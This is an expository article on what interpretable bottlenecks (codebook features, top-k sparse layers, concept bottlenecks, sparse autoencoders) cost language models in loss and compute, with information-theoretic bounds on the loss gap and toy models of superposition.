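# What interpretable bottlenecks cost neural networks in performance

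## What a representation bottleneck is and how its cost is measured

An interpretable bottleneck is a component of a neural network that passes only a restricted version of the network's internal state to later computation, in a form that people may be able to read. It might pass a few entries from a fixed list, a few active units out of thousands, or scores for concepts that people have named. Later parts of the network cannot use the information that the bottleneck leaves out, so their predictions may get worse. Researchers have measured how much worse in a fair number of cases, mostly in language models.

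Those models are nearly all transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of numbers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to this running vector, called the *residual stream*, from which later layers take their input. The vector for a given token at a given layer is the *hidden state*. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token that could come next.

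Anyone with a copy of the model can print all these numbers. Making sense of them is the hard part, and Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, give two reasons. Hidden states are dense, so many different pieces of information sit mixed together in one vector. They are also continuous, so no piece of information is ever fully off, only fainter, and a reader can never safely ignore it. Looking at one unit at a time does not help much. Most neurons in language models are *polysemantic*, which Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, define as responding to many unrelated inputs. The usual explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap. (A *feature* here is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the hidden state.)

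### Four kinds of bottleneck

The loosest kind of bottleneck penalizes the information a hidden state carries. For example, a network can add random noise to every coordinate of the hidden state and train with a loss that rises as the noise shrinks. Training then keeps the noise low only on coordinates that matter for the prediction, and noise obscures the rest. The penalty limits the amount of information but not how it is encoded, so the surviving coordinates need not mean anything to a person.

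Discrete codes restrict the form of a representation through vector quantisation, which replaces a continuous vector with the nearest entries in a finite list. In the version that Tamkin and colleagues built, the list is called a *codebook* and its entries are learned vectors called *codes*. The network compares its activation vector with every code by cosine similarity, picks the k most similar, and passes on their sum in place of the original. With k = 1, one entry number specifies the component's whole output for a token. The network applies the codebooks just before adding each component's output to the residual stream, so they restrict what each component adds, but the running total is still a rich mixture.

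A third kind of bottleneck keeps the vectors continuous but limits how many units can be active. The sparse transformer of Korznikov and colleagues has 8,192 feedforward neurons in each layer, and a *top-k* rule keeps the 8 largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The output is then a weighted sum of 8 known vectors. Making each neuron fire so rarely is meant to force it to specialise.

In a bottleneck with named concepts, people choose in advance what each unit represents. A bird classifier, for example, first scores each photograph for concepts such as "yellow belly" and "hooked beak", then picks the species from those scores alone. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) describes the standard design as a concept predictor followed by a linear layer, and its characteristic failure as *leakage*, in which a unit carries information beyond what its label says. The "hooked beak" score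 might also encode the species, in which case the classifier would stay accurate but the concept scores would no longer correctly explain its predictions.

Like representation bottlenecks, sparse weights trade performance for interpretability, but they restrict a network's connections more than its hidden state. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

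### When the bottleneck goes in

A researcher can train a network with the bottleneck from the start, add the bottleneck to a trained network and fine-tune the network (continue training so that it adapts), or add the bottleneck to a trained network without changing the weights. The measured performance loss means something different in each case.

Training from scratch lets the network organise itself around the restriction, but it also requires a second, unrestricted network for comparison, and training a fair one takes a lot of compute. Fine-tuning takes less, and the original model serves as the reference, though it has missed the extra training. When the bottleneck is added to a finished model, the same network with the bottleneck switched off is an exact reference. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rebuilds a hidden state from a few active units out of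 many. Running the model on the rebuilt state (*splicing*) shows how much the rebuilding lost. Because the model hasn't adjusted to the bottleneck, this measurement could overstate the loss in a network trained with the same restriction. Tamkin and colleagues saw a difference of this sort in preliminary runs, where performance was significantly worse when they trained only the codebooks and froze the language model than when they trained both.

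### Units of cost

The basic measure is *loss*, the average negative log-probability that a language model gives the correct next token:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

The loss is measured in *nats* when it is computed with natural logarithms, and lower is better. *Perplexity* is $e$ raised to the loss. A perplexity of 11 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. The *loss gap* is the loss of the bottlenecked model minus that of a comparison model without the bottleneck. In language-model studies, the comparison model is usually *dense*, meaning that it has no sparsity or bottleneck constraint.

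If a bottleneck raises loss from 2.40 to 2.60 nats, perplexity rises 22%, from $e^{2.40} \approx 11.0$ to $e^{2.60} \approx 13.5$. Any increase of 0.20 nats has the same effect, because $e^{0.20} \approx 1.22$. Raw losses can't be compared directly across datasets. The sparse transformer reaches a loss of 1.466 on simple children's stories, while a much larger dense model in the codebook experiments reaches 2.41 on Wikipedia articles, and a good part of that difference comes from the text.

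Is 0.20 nats a lot? In compute, yes. The *compute multiplier* is the number of times more training compute a bottlenecked model needs to reach the same loss as a dense one, and it tends to be large because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained ordinary language models at a range of sizes and found that the best achievable loss fell roughly as compute to the power −0.060. On that curve, going from 2.60 down to 2.40 takes

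$$\left(\frac{2.60}{2.40}\right)^{1/0.060} \approx 3.8$$

times as much compute. If a bottlenecked model follows the same curve from a worse starting point, 3.8 is also its compute multiplier. An equal step from 3.60 to 3.40 would take only about 2.6 times as much, so the same gap in nats is dearer for a better model. The effect is probably stronger than this arithmetic suggests. A simple power law has no floor, whereas a second fit by Madsen and colleagues puts the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, at 1.857 nats, and progress gets harder as a model comes near it. The conversion also depends on the data and the training recipe, so 3.8 is an illustration and no constant of nature.

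Two measures of the same autoencoder's effect on performance can give very different impressions. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) inserted an autoencoder with 16 million units into GPT-4. A common score, *loss recovered*, is the share of the increase in loss from zeroing the hidden state that the reconstruction avoids. The autoencoder scored 98.2%, but the modified model's loss was equal to that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The researchers preferred the compute comparison because zeroing the hidden state is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction gets a high loss-recovered score.

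Researchers can also measure the multiplier directly by training both kinds of model until their losses match. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* for a transformer with a sparse bottleneck before every feedforward block. At 1.3 billion parameters, it needed 20 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.808. A dense model came within 1% of that loss after 3.0 billion tokens, a ratio of 6.7. The bottleneck also slowed training by a factor of 1.22 per token. Multiplying these factors gives about 8, the lower end of Mack and colleagues' overall estimate of 8 to 14. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate a multiplier of 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse models.

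Benchmark scores are the most familiar measure of a bottleneck's effect on performance, but often the least sensitive, because the score of a model near the floor can't drop much further. Madsen and colleagues' Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model with a concept bottleneck, scored 0.298 on MMLU at the end of its main training run. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 0.25. If a bottleneck erased everything a model at this level had learned about the exam's subjects, the score would drop by only about five percentage points. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, Steerling-8B scored 0.004, so a model at that level could lose all its programming ability with almost no change in score. Equal benchmark scores at these levels are therefore weak evidence that a bottleneck doesn't reduce performance.

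### Stand-ins for interpretability

The gain in interpretability is harder to measure than the loss in performance. Nobody has a direct measure of how well people could understand a network, so studies use indirect ones. Mack and colleagues find that the word "feature" is used for at least three things: a direction that an autoencoder returns, a component on which the network's computation depends, and a property of the data itself. This distinction matters because a unit can closely match a property of the data even if the network doesn't use it.

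*Detection precision* is the share of a unit's firings on which a given property is present. Tamkin and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 known states. They took the codes that seemed to stand for states and compared each with the best single neuron at equal recall (the share of the property's occurrences on which the unit fires). The codes averaged 97.1% precision and the neurons 70.5%. Precision is a better measure here than accuracy, as Panousis and Marcos point out for named concepts. If 5 concepts out of 100 are present in an image, a model that marks every concept absent is 95% accurate. Measuring detection precision requires someone to supply the list of properties. The list is complete for the artificial machine, but for ordinary text it reflects the researcher's guess about what a network ought to represent, a weakness that Gao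 and colleagues acknowledge in their own tests of autoencoders against 61 classification datasets.

*Automated explanation scores* don't use the list. In the sparse-transformer study, a language model was given the text that most strongly activated a neuron and wrote a description of it. The model then used only that description to predict whether the neuron was active or silent on each of 20 new examples. Guessing scores 0.5. Across 100 randomly chosen neurons, the sparse transformer scored 0.866, a dense model with the same loss scored 0.605, and a dense model with the same number of neurons scored 0.667.

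That is a big difference, but a high score of this kind can be easy to get. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings the explanation scores were similar, especially for the larger models. The units from random networks mostly tracked single tokens, which involve no learned computation but are easy to describe, so they can score well. A score can also be high because the description is too broad. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" scored well under an earlier method. Comparing with trained dense models, as the sparse-transformer study did, gives some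 protection against these problems. A stricter check would be to score the same sparse architecture with random weights.

*Circuit size* measures the interpretability of whole computations rather than single units. A *circuit* is a subset of the network that can carry out a task alone, and a small one is easier to trace by hand. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues deleted parts of a network until they had the smallest circuit that still met a target loss. Circuits in their weight-sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than in a dense model with comparable pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and some of their circuits still contain units that do several jobs. A small circuit for one easy task also leaves the rest of the network unexplained. *Individual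 Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) suggests that this is most of the network, since only about 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights in two weight-sparse models passed a robust test of interpretability. The figure for a dense model was about 1%.

*Interventions* test whether the network uses a unit. Tamkin and colleagues replaced the code for one state of their artificial machine with the code for another, and the predictions moved towards those for the new state. Making the swap in only one of the feedforward layers had much less effect, so the result depends on how much of the network the researcher overwrites. Interventions can also make the output worse. When Madsen and colleagues pushed Steerling-8B towards chosen concepts after its main training run, a language-model judge rated the presence of the concept at 1.07 out of 2, against 0.91 when they asked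 for it in the prompt, but rated text quality at 0.97, against 1.59 for prompting. A unit that has the effect its label predicts when forced on may still do other things the rest of the time.

These measures can rank the same models differently. The bottleneck of Mack and colleagues scored higher than two kinds of sparse autoencoder at detecting known properties with a few units (0.802 against 0.786 and 0.769), but lower than both on automated explanations (0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891). A claim that a bottleneck improves interpretability for a given loss in performance therefore needs to name the measure of interpretability.

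### Confounds

The measured drop in performance can be wrong because the two models differ in more than the bottleneck. The most common problem is unequal training data. Matching models on loss usually means training the bottlenecked one on more text, and in the comparison by Mack and colleagues it had seen 6.7 times as much as the dense model. It then scored 0.385 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, against the dense model's 0.370. This is fair evidence that the bottleneck sets no obvious limit on performance at that level, but the bottleneck may still do damage that the extra text made up for.

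A bottleneck can also add parameters, because its codebook or list of concepts must be stored, and in a small model these can outnumber all the others. The concept module of Madsen and colleagues holds about 89% of all parameters when the rest of the network is at the 10-million scale, and about 4% in Steerling-8B. If the performance penalty shrinks between those sizes, part of the change may come from the module's smaller share of the parameters. Extra width can also hide a penalty when models are compared by loss. The sparse transformer has eight times as many feedforward neurons as the dense model whose loss it equals.

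An undertrained baseline can hide the performance lost to a bottleneck. Tamkin and colleagues started with a small model that had a loss of 1.82 nats on children's stories. After they added codebooks as a bottleneck and fine-tuned the model, its loss fell to 1.66, an apparent improvement of 0.16. But when they fine-tuned the original model without codebooks, its loss fell to 1.57, so the bottleneck made the loss 0.09 nats higher than fine-tuning alone.

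## What information theory says about the loss

If a bottleneck removes information that the next token depends on, training cannot restore it, and the loss goes up. Information theory gives the smallest possible increase. Measured loss gaps are often larger than this minimum, and the excess must have causes other than the missing information.

The *entropy* H(Y) is the uncertainty about a variable Y, in bits or nats (one bit is 0.693 nats), and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains after learning X. The *mutual information* I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. For a language model, X is the text so far and Y is the next token. T is what the bottleneck passes on.

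### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, looked for a short summary T of X that keeps as much as possible of what matters for Y. They minimise

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

over all rules, random ones included, that turn X into T. I(X;T) is the total information that T keeps about the input, useful or not, and I(T;Y) is the information it keeps about the target. The number β sets the exchange rate between them. At β = 0 the best rule maps every input to the same T, and as β grows T becomes as detailed as you like. T can never hold more information about Y than about X, so it pays to keep nothing at all until β exceeds 1. Sweeping β traces out a concave curve, which *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes as the border between feasible and unfeasible combinations of compression and prediction.

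The method grew out of *rate-distortion theory*, Claude Shannon's account of how few bits can describe a signal if the average distortion must stay below a set level. Somebody has to choose the distortion measure first, and Tishby and colleagues point out that this amounts to choosing which features matter. A transcript of speech has far lower entropy than the recording, for example, but a measure of error in the sound wave would never single out the words. The information bottleneck asks for a target variable Y instead, and a distortion measure then comes out of the mathematics:

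$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid t)\big]$$

This is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average extra log loss from predicting with p(y|t) when outcomes follow p(y|x). Two contexts can therefore share a value of T with little extra loss if they lead to similar predictions.

Solving the problem exactly takes the joint distribution of X and Y, which nobody has for images or text. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both terms with bounds that a neural network can optimise:

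$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{t\sim p(t\mid x_n)}\big[-\log q(y_n\mid t)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(t\mid x_n)\,\|\,r(t)\big]$$

An encoder network maps each input to the mean and spread of a Gaussian and draws t from it. A decoder q then predicts y from t, and its average log loss is the left-hand term. The KL term compares the encoder's distribution with a fixed Gaussian r, and its average is an upper bound on I(X;T). In this version β multiplies the compression term, so a larger β means heavier compression.

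On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the error rate rose sharply once β passed about 0.01. At that point, fewer than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits about the image got through, too few to tell ten digits apart. The best results came at lower values of β, where the KL term was on the order of 10 to 100 bits, or roughly 3 to 30 times the 3.3-bit minimum. The KL term can overstate the true information, but a network may still do best with many more bits than it takes to name the right answer.

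### The smallest possible loss gap

Nobody can predict Y from X better, under log loss, than by giving the true probabilities p(y|x). The average loss is then H(Y|X), by a lemma in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021). By the same lemma, a predictor that sees only T can do no better than H(Y|T). Since T comes from X alone, someone who already knows X learns nothing about Y from T, which means that H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,T). The smallest possible gap is therefore

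$$H(Y\mid T) - H(Y\mid X) = H(Y\mid T) - H(Y\mid X,T) = I(X;Y\mid T).$$

I(X;Y|T) is the information about the next token Y that the text X contains but the bottleneck T drops. It equals I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), which *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) rewrites as the average KL divergence between predictions from the full and reduced inputs. So the distortion measure that Tishby and colleagues derived is the loss gap. This gap is never negative, and *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (2025) notes that the same is true of the gap in the best achievable score under other kinds of loss.

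Suppose there are two possible next tokens and two equally common contexts, and token A follows one context with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A predictor that can tell the contexts apart has an average loss of 0.33 nats. If T merges them, the best prediction is 50:50, which raises the loss by 0.37 nats to 0.69. If the two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8, merging the contexts would add only 0.01 nats.

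That smaller loss wouldn't change accuracy, because A is the more likely token in both contexts. This is one reason to measure bottlenecks in nats. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) gives a more formal reason by showing that, up to a constant factor, log loss yields the only measure of predictive benefit under which replacing data with an equally informative summary can't make extra information look more useful.

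Tamkin and colleagues saw trained codebooks merge situations in this way, with little added loss. In their artificial machine with 100 known states, one code sometimes covered several situations whose next-token probabilities were much more similar than those of random pairs.

### Counting the bits

A discrete bottleneck limits I(X;T). If the network picks k codes from a list of 10,000, T can take only $\binom{10{,}000}{k}$ different values, so it carries at most $\log_2 \binom{10{,}000}{k}$ bits. Tamkin and colleagues calculated this limit for 1, 8 and 100 codes and compared it with ordinary vectors. The same formula gives the limit for 64 codes. Adding 16 bits for the strength of each active unit gives the limit for a top-k layer like the sparse transformer's.

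| What passes for each token | Most bits it can carry |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10,000 codes | 13.3 |
| 8 of 10,000 codes | 91 |
| 8 of 8,192 units, with 16-bit strengths | 217 |
| 64 of 10,000 codes | 554 |
| 100 of 10,000 codes | 804 |
| 1,024 numbers at 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each | 16,384 |

These are upper limits, and actual use can fall well below them. In one model of the artificial machine, the first feedforward codebook used 11 of its 10,000 codes, so it could carry at most 3.5 bits.

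A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits of entropy, so the text so far, X, can't hold more than 15.6 bits of information about the next token, Y. A bottleneck T with a capacity of C bits holds at most C bits about Y, so the gap is at least I(X;Y) − C. With 91 bits of capacity, this lower bound is far below zero, so the limit on capacity doesn't force any loss.

That doesn't prove that 91 bits are enough. A language model has to pass on probabilities for many tokens, and conveying these exactly can take many more bits than naming one token. *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited* puts the minimum capacity at the entropy of the predictions, or somewhat lower if several predictions are encoded together. In ordinary text almost every context gives slightly different probabilities, so this entropy is large. Small errors in the probabilities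 add little to the loss, though, as the 0.01-nat example shows. Ninety-one bits could name the five most likely tokens (78 bits) and leave 13 bits to describe their probabilities roughly. With 554 bits, the model could name 25 tokens and use 6 bits for the probability of each. A scheme like this would work well after "the United States of" but badly at the start of a new sentence.

Tamkin and colleagues measured loss gaps of 0.33 nats with 8 codes per attention head and 0.14 nats with 64 in their 410-million-parameter model. A shortage of bits is unlikely to explain these gaps, especially given how the network's components are connected.

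### What else could cause the gap

The derivation assumes that everything the network uses passes through T. *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) distinguishes the condition that T depends only on X from the condition that the prediction depends on X only through T. A residual stream that bypasses the bottleneck breaks the second condition. If later layers receive both T and an unrestricted vector R, the smallest possible gap is I(X;Y|T,R). This is never larger than I(X;Y|T), and it is zero if R holds all the information X carries about Y.

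A valid count of the information available to the codebook model has to include every path. Information from earlier tokens reaches a given position only through the attention heads. The model has 24 layers of 16 heads, and each head has its own 91-bit codebook, so up to about 35,000 bits can arrive for every token. That is more than twice what the model's 1,024-number hidden state can hold at 16 bits per number. The tightness of each codebook is therefore a very poor measure of the information available to the whole network.

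One possible explanation for the gap is that a hidden state serves more than one prediction, because later tokens also read it through attention. Hahn and Futrell (2019), in *Estimating Predictive Rate–Distortion Curves via Neural Variational Inference*, describe the version of the bottleneck that fits this case, in which a code Z summarises the past of a sequence and must predict its entire future. The minimum loss is then I(past; future | Z), and six arbitrary future tokens alone could take more than 91 bits. Real text needs fewer because the past leaves much of the future undetermined, and a transformer can spread the information across the states it keeps for every earlier token. There is a hint of this in one codebook model, where a code for fighting and violence fired on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information at nearby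 tokens and retrieves it later.

The artificial machine allows a cleaner test because we know exactly what information is needed to predict its sequences. Each state has two digits, and 10 equally likely states can follow it. After a complete state, the future depends only on which of the 100 states it was. After the first digit of a new state, it depends on the previous state and that digit, which have 686 possible combinations. A single codebook of 10,000 codes can give each of these 786 situations its own code, which would be enough to predict the next token and all later ones as well as possible. Yet when Tamkin and colleagues allowed one code per component, in both the attention heads and the feedforward layers, loss rose from 1.179 to 1.269 nats, and the share of valid moves between states in generated sequences fell from 97% to 64%. Since neither a shortage of bits nor the need to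 predict later tokens can explain this, the remaining explanation is how the network computes with the codes and learns them.

The rest of the network has to decode what it receives. Hahn and Futrell prove that a decoder whose predictions differ from the true p(y|z) always has a loss above the conditional entropy. The loss gap that a researcher measures between two trained networks therefore has three parts:

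$$\text{loss gap} = I(X;Y\mid T) + E_T - E_X$$

Here $E_T$ is the excess loss of the bottlenecked network over an ideal predictor that sees only T, and $E_X$ is the excess loss of the dense network over an ideal predictor that sees all of X. If the network has a bypass, T must also include everything that passes through it. Information theory gives a minimum only for I(X;Y|T). A bottleneck that makes decoding harder raises $E_T$, and therefore the gap, even if no relevant information is missing. The gap can also be negative if $E_X$ is larger than $E_T$.

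Decoding is a particular problem for codes that people are supposed to read. Choosing eight codes from 10,000 gives about 2.5 × 10²⁷ combinations, or 91 bits. A network could use all 91 bits by treating each combination as an arbitrary serial number, but then no code would mean anything by itself, and later layers would need to recognise every combination separately. Codes with separate, stable meanings are easier to read and compute with, but they leave most combinations unused. The usable capacity of a readable bottleneck is therefore probably well below the count in the table, though nobody has a formula for how far below.

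Training through discrete choices is difficult too. A tiny change in an activation usually doesn't change which codes are chosen, so the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights, is zero almost everywhere. Tamkin and colleagues used a standard workaround, the *straight-through estimator*, which sends gradients only to the codes that the network chose. A code that is never chosen therefore gets no gradient to improve it. In the one-code model of the artificial machine, most codes were inactive by the end of training. But starting with fewer codes lowered accuracy, so the spare codes seem to help during training.

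Changing only the training can isolate this effect, because the bit count stays the same. For one codebook design on Wikipedia text, Tamkin and colleagues increased the learning rate for the codes tenfold, which raised accuracy by 4–5% and made training more stable. In the artificial machine, with codebooks only on the attention heads, starting from random weights instead of a trained network lowered the share of valid moves from 96% to 52%. The pretrained network had more training in total, which could explain some of that difference, but the learning-rate result doesn't have this problem. At least part of the measured gap is a failure to find a good solution, and better training methods could shrink it.

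### Do networks compress by themselves?

An explicit bottleneck might have little left to remove if ordinary networks already discard irrelevant information as they learn. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) claimed that ordinary networks do this. They tracked how much information each layer held about the input, I(X;T), and about the label, I(T;Y), and reported two phases of training. Information about the label rises quickly in the fitting phase. Information about the input then falls in a slower compression phase, although nothing in the loss rewards this. They attributed the compression to random variation between batches, which they said dominates the gradient once the training error is low and makes the weights drift towards solutions that keep less detail.

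Andrew Saxe and colleagues objected in 2018 that compression depends on the activation function. According to *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019), they found it only with saturating functions such as tanh, which flatten out for large inputs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that Saxe's group had estimated mutual information poorly. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) later reported both phases on MNIST in a network with ReLU activations, which don't saturate for positive inputs.

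The mutual information in dispute, I(X;T), may not even be meaningful. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) cites a result by Amjad and Geiger that I(X;T) is infinite for some deterministic networks with continuous inputs and one-to-one activations such as the sigmoid. On a finite dataset, it equals the entropy of the data as long as no two inputs share a hidden state, so it stays constant throughout training. To get a number that changes, researchers round activations into bins or add noise. When activations saturate, many land in the same few bins, and the estimate drops even though the network still separates the inputs. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues argued in 2019 that the apparent compression reflects geometry, as the hidden states of similar inputs bunch together.

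That bunching may still be useful, but it doesn't justify assuming that networks lose information in general, or that a bottleneck removes only what training would have removed anyway. Discrete codes avoid the measurement problem because T has finitely many values, so I(X;T) is finite.

### Performance on new samples

A network can also lose performance by fitting accidents of its training set, and a bottleneck might help here by leaving less room for them. The *generalisation gap* Δ is the expected loss on new samples from the same distribution minus the loss on the training samples. Kawaguchi and colleagues begin with an earlier conjecture that, with probability at least 1 − δ over a training set of n samples,

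$$\Delta \le \sqrt{\frac{2^{I(X;T)} + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound is false when the encoder learns from the same samples. An encoder could memorise the training set, output the correct label for each example in it, and guess on everything else. For a yes-or-no label, T would hold at most one bit and training error would be zero, but performance on new samples would be no better than chance. Even if the bound were true, it would be too loose to help with most language-model bottlenecks. At 91 bits, its numerator is about 2.5 × 10²⁷, which makes it useless for any dataset that exists.

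Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore add a term for what the encoder itself has absorbed. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their main bound is

$$\Delta \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{I(X;T\mid Y) + I(\phi;S) + 1}{n}},$$

where φ is the trained encoder and S the training set. I(X;T|Y) is the information that T keeps about the input beyond what it says about the label, and I(φ;S) measures how much the encoder depends on the particular samples it saw. The exponential has gone. In their experiments, estimates of these terms predicted the generalisation gap well. They describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to control the gap, though not a necessary one.

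For a large model, I(φ;S) could be far larger than the other terms. An encoder with 400 million 16-bit parameters can hold up to 6.4 billion bits about its training data, while replacing a 16,384-bit hidden state with a 91-bit code saves only about 16,000 bits. The true value of I(φ;S) is surely far below 6.4 billion bits, but a narrow T does not directly reduce it.

*Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024) disputes the bound, arguing that it actually depends on entropies and that one factor grows roughly as $2^{H(T\mid Y)}$. This factor doesn't increase with the sample size n, so it can look like a constant in a statement about very large samples. But for a codebook it could be as large as 2⁹¹, which would bring back the exponential that the theorem was supposed to remove. Until someone settles the dispute, the bound is weak support for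 expecting a bottleneck to improve generalisation at language-model scale.

Experiments on small problems show a modest benefit. Alemi and colleagues got an error of 1.13% on MNIST with their bottleneck and 1.38% with an ordinary network. Language models usually see each piece of text only a few times, so they tend to have less overfitting for a bottleneck to reduce. A bottleneck that narrows the generalisation gap will still raise the loss on new text if it raises the training loss by more. None of these bounds covers data from a different distribution.

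### Could a readable model be just as good?

The minimum loss gap depends on which T the designer can accept. If some readable T keeps nearly all of X's information about Y, I(X;Y|T) is close to zero and requiring interpretability adds almost no loss. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gave the best-known argument for expecting such a T to exist in a 2019 paper against black-box models for high-stakes decisions. Many models often fit the same data about equally well. She calls these near-best models the *Rashomon set*, and argues that if the set is large, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand. In one of her examples, a list of three rules based on age, sex and number of prior offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts.

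This argument is a good reason to try for a readable model and not to assume that a trade-off must exist, but it doesn't prove that there is none. A set of models can be enormous without containing a readable one. For example, reordering the 8,192 neurons in one layer of a transformer gives 8,192 factorial networks that compute the same function and are equally hard to understand. Rudin's strongest cases also use tables whose columns already mean something to people, whereas a language model has to build its own features from raw text. And training may not find a good readable model even if one exists. In the artificial machine, 10,000 codes were more than enough to give every situation its own code, but the trained network was still 0.09 nats worse.

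## How many features a representation can hold

If every feature in a hidden state gets its own unit, a state of 1,024 numbers can hold 1,024 features. Ordinary networks seem to exceed this limit through superposition, in which features share dimensions and interfere with one another a little. An interpretable bottleneck is usually designed to undo this sharing, so the network has to drop features or become wider. The resulting loss in performance or increase in size depends heavily on how rare the features are.

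Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this trade-off in very small networks. Nobody has a list of the true features of real text, so they made up data with known features. Each input x gives the strengths of n features. A feature is absent (strength 0) with a set probability, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a vector h with only m dimensions, where m is less than n, and then tries to recover it:

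$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. The bias b adds a constant to each output, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the sum of $I_i(x_i - x'_i)^2$ over all features, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature i.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and both have importance 1. They can share the dimension with weights of opposite sign, W = [1, −1], and bias b = 0. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

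| Features on | h | Outputs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Second only | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Sharing fails only when both features are on, which happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p². If the network stores only one feature, it makes an error of 1 whenever the other is on, so the expected error is p. At p = 0.05 the errors are 0.005 for sharing and 0.05 for storing one feature, a factor of 10. At p = 0.01 the factor is 50, and at p = 0.5 sharing has no advantage.

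The ReLU makes this possible. Without it, the output for the absent feature would be −1 instead of 0 whenever the other feature was on, and the expected error would rise to 2p, which is higher than the error from ignoring one feature.

The choice also depends on how important each feature is. If the first feature has importance $I_1$ and the second has $I_2$, sharing gives a loss of $(I_1 + I_2)p^2$ and dropping the second gives a loss of $I_2\,p$, so sharing is better when $p$ is below $I_2/(I_1+I_2)$. A feature one tenth as important as its partner should share only if each is on less than about 9% of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size on features of varying strength and found the same choice between sharing and dropping, with a sharp change from one to the other.

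### Packing more features as they get rarer

The network had two dimensions for storing five features of unequal importance. When all five features were always present, it stored only the two most important, in directions at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

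Neighbouring features in a pentagon overlap positively, so when one is on, its neighbours look slightly on too. ReLU alone can't remove this false signal, so the network learns a negative bias that makes ReLU set small positive values to zero.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure the fraction of a dimension that feature i takes up, which they call its *capacity*:

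$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}, \qquad 0 \le C_i \le 1, \qquad \sum_i C_i \le m$$

The denominator adds up the overlaps between feature i and every feature, including itself. A stored feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1, and an ignored feature has a capacity of 0. In the two-feature example the denominator is 1 + 1, so each feature has a capacity of 1/2. Each feature in a regular pentagon has a capacity of 2/5. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so once a network is using all its capacity, giving more to one feature means taking some from another.

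The best allocation gives capacity to the features where it reduces the loss most. A very important feature may warrant more capacity even when it already has a whole dimension, while an unimportant one may warrant none. Features in between share the remaining capacity, divided so that giving a little more to any of them would reduce the loss equally.

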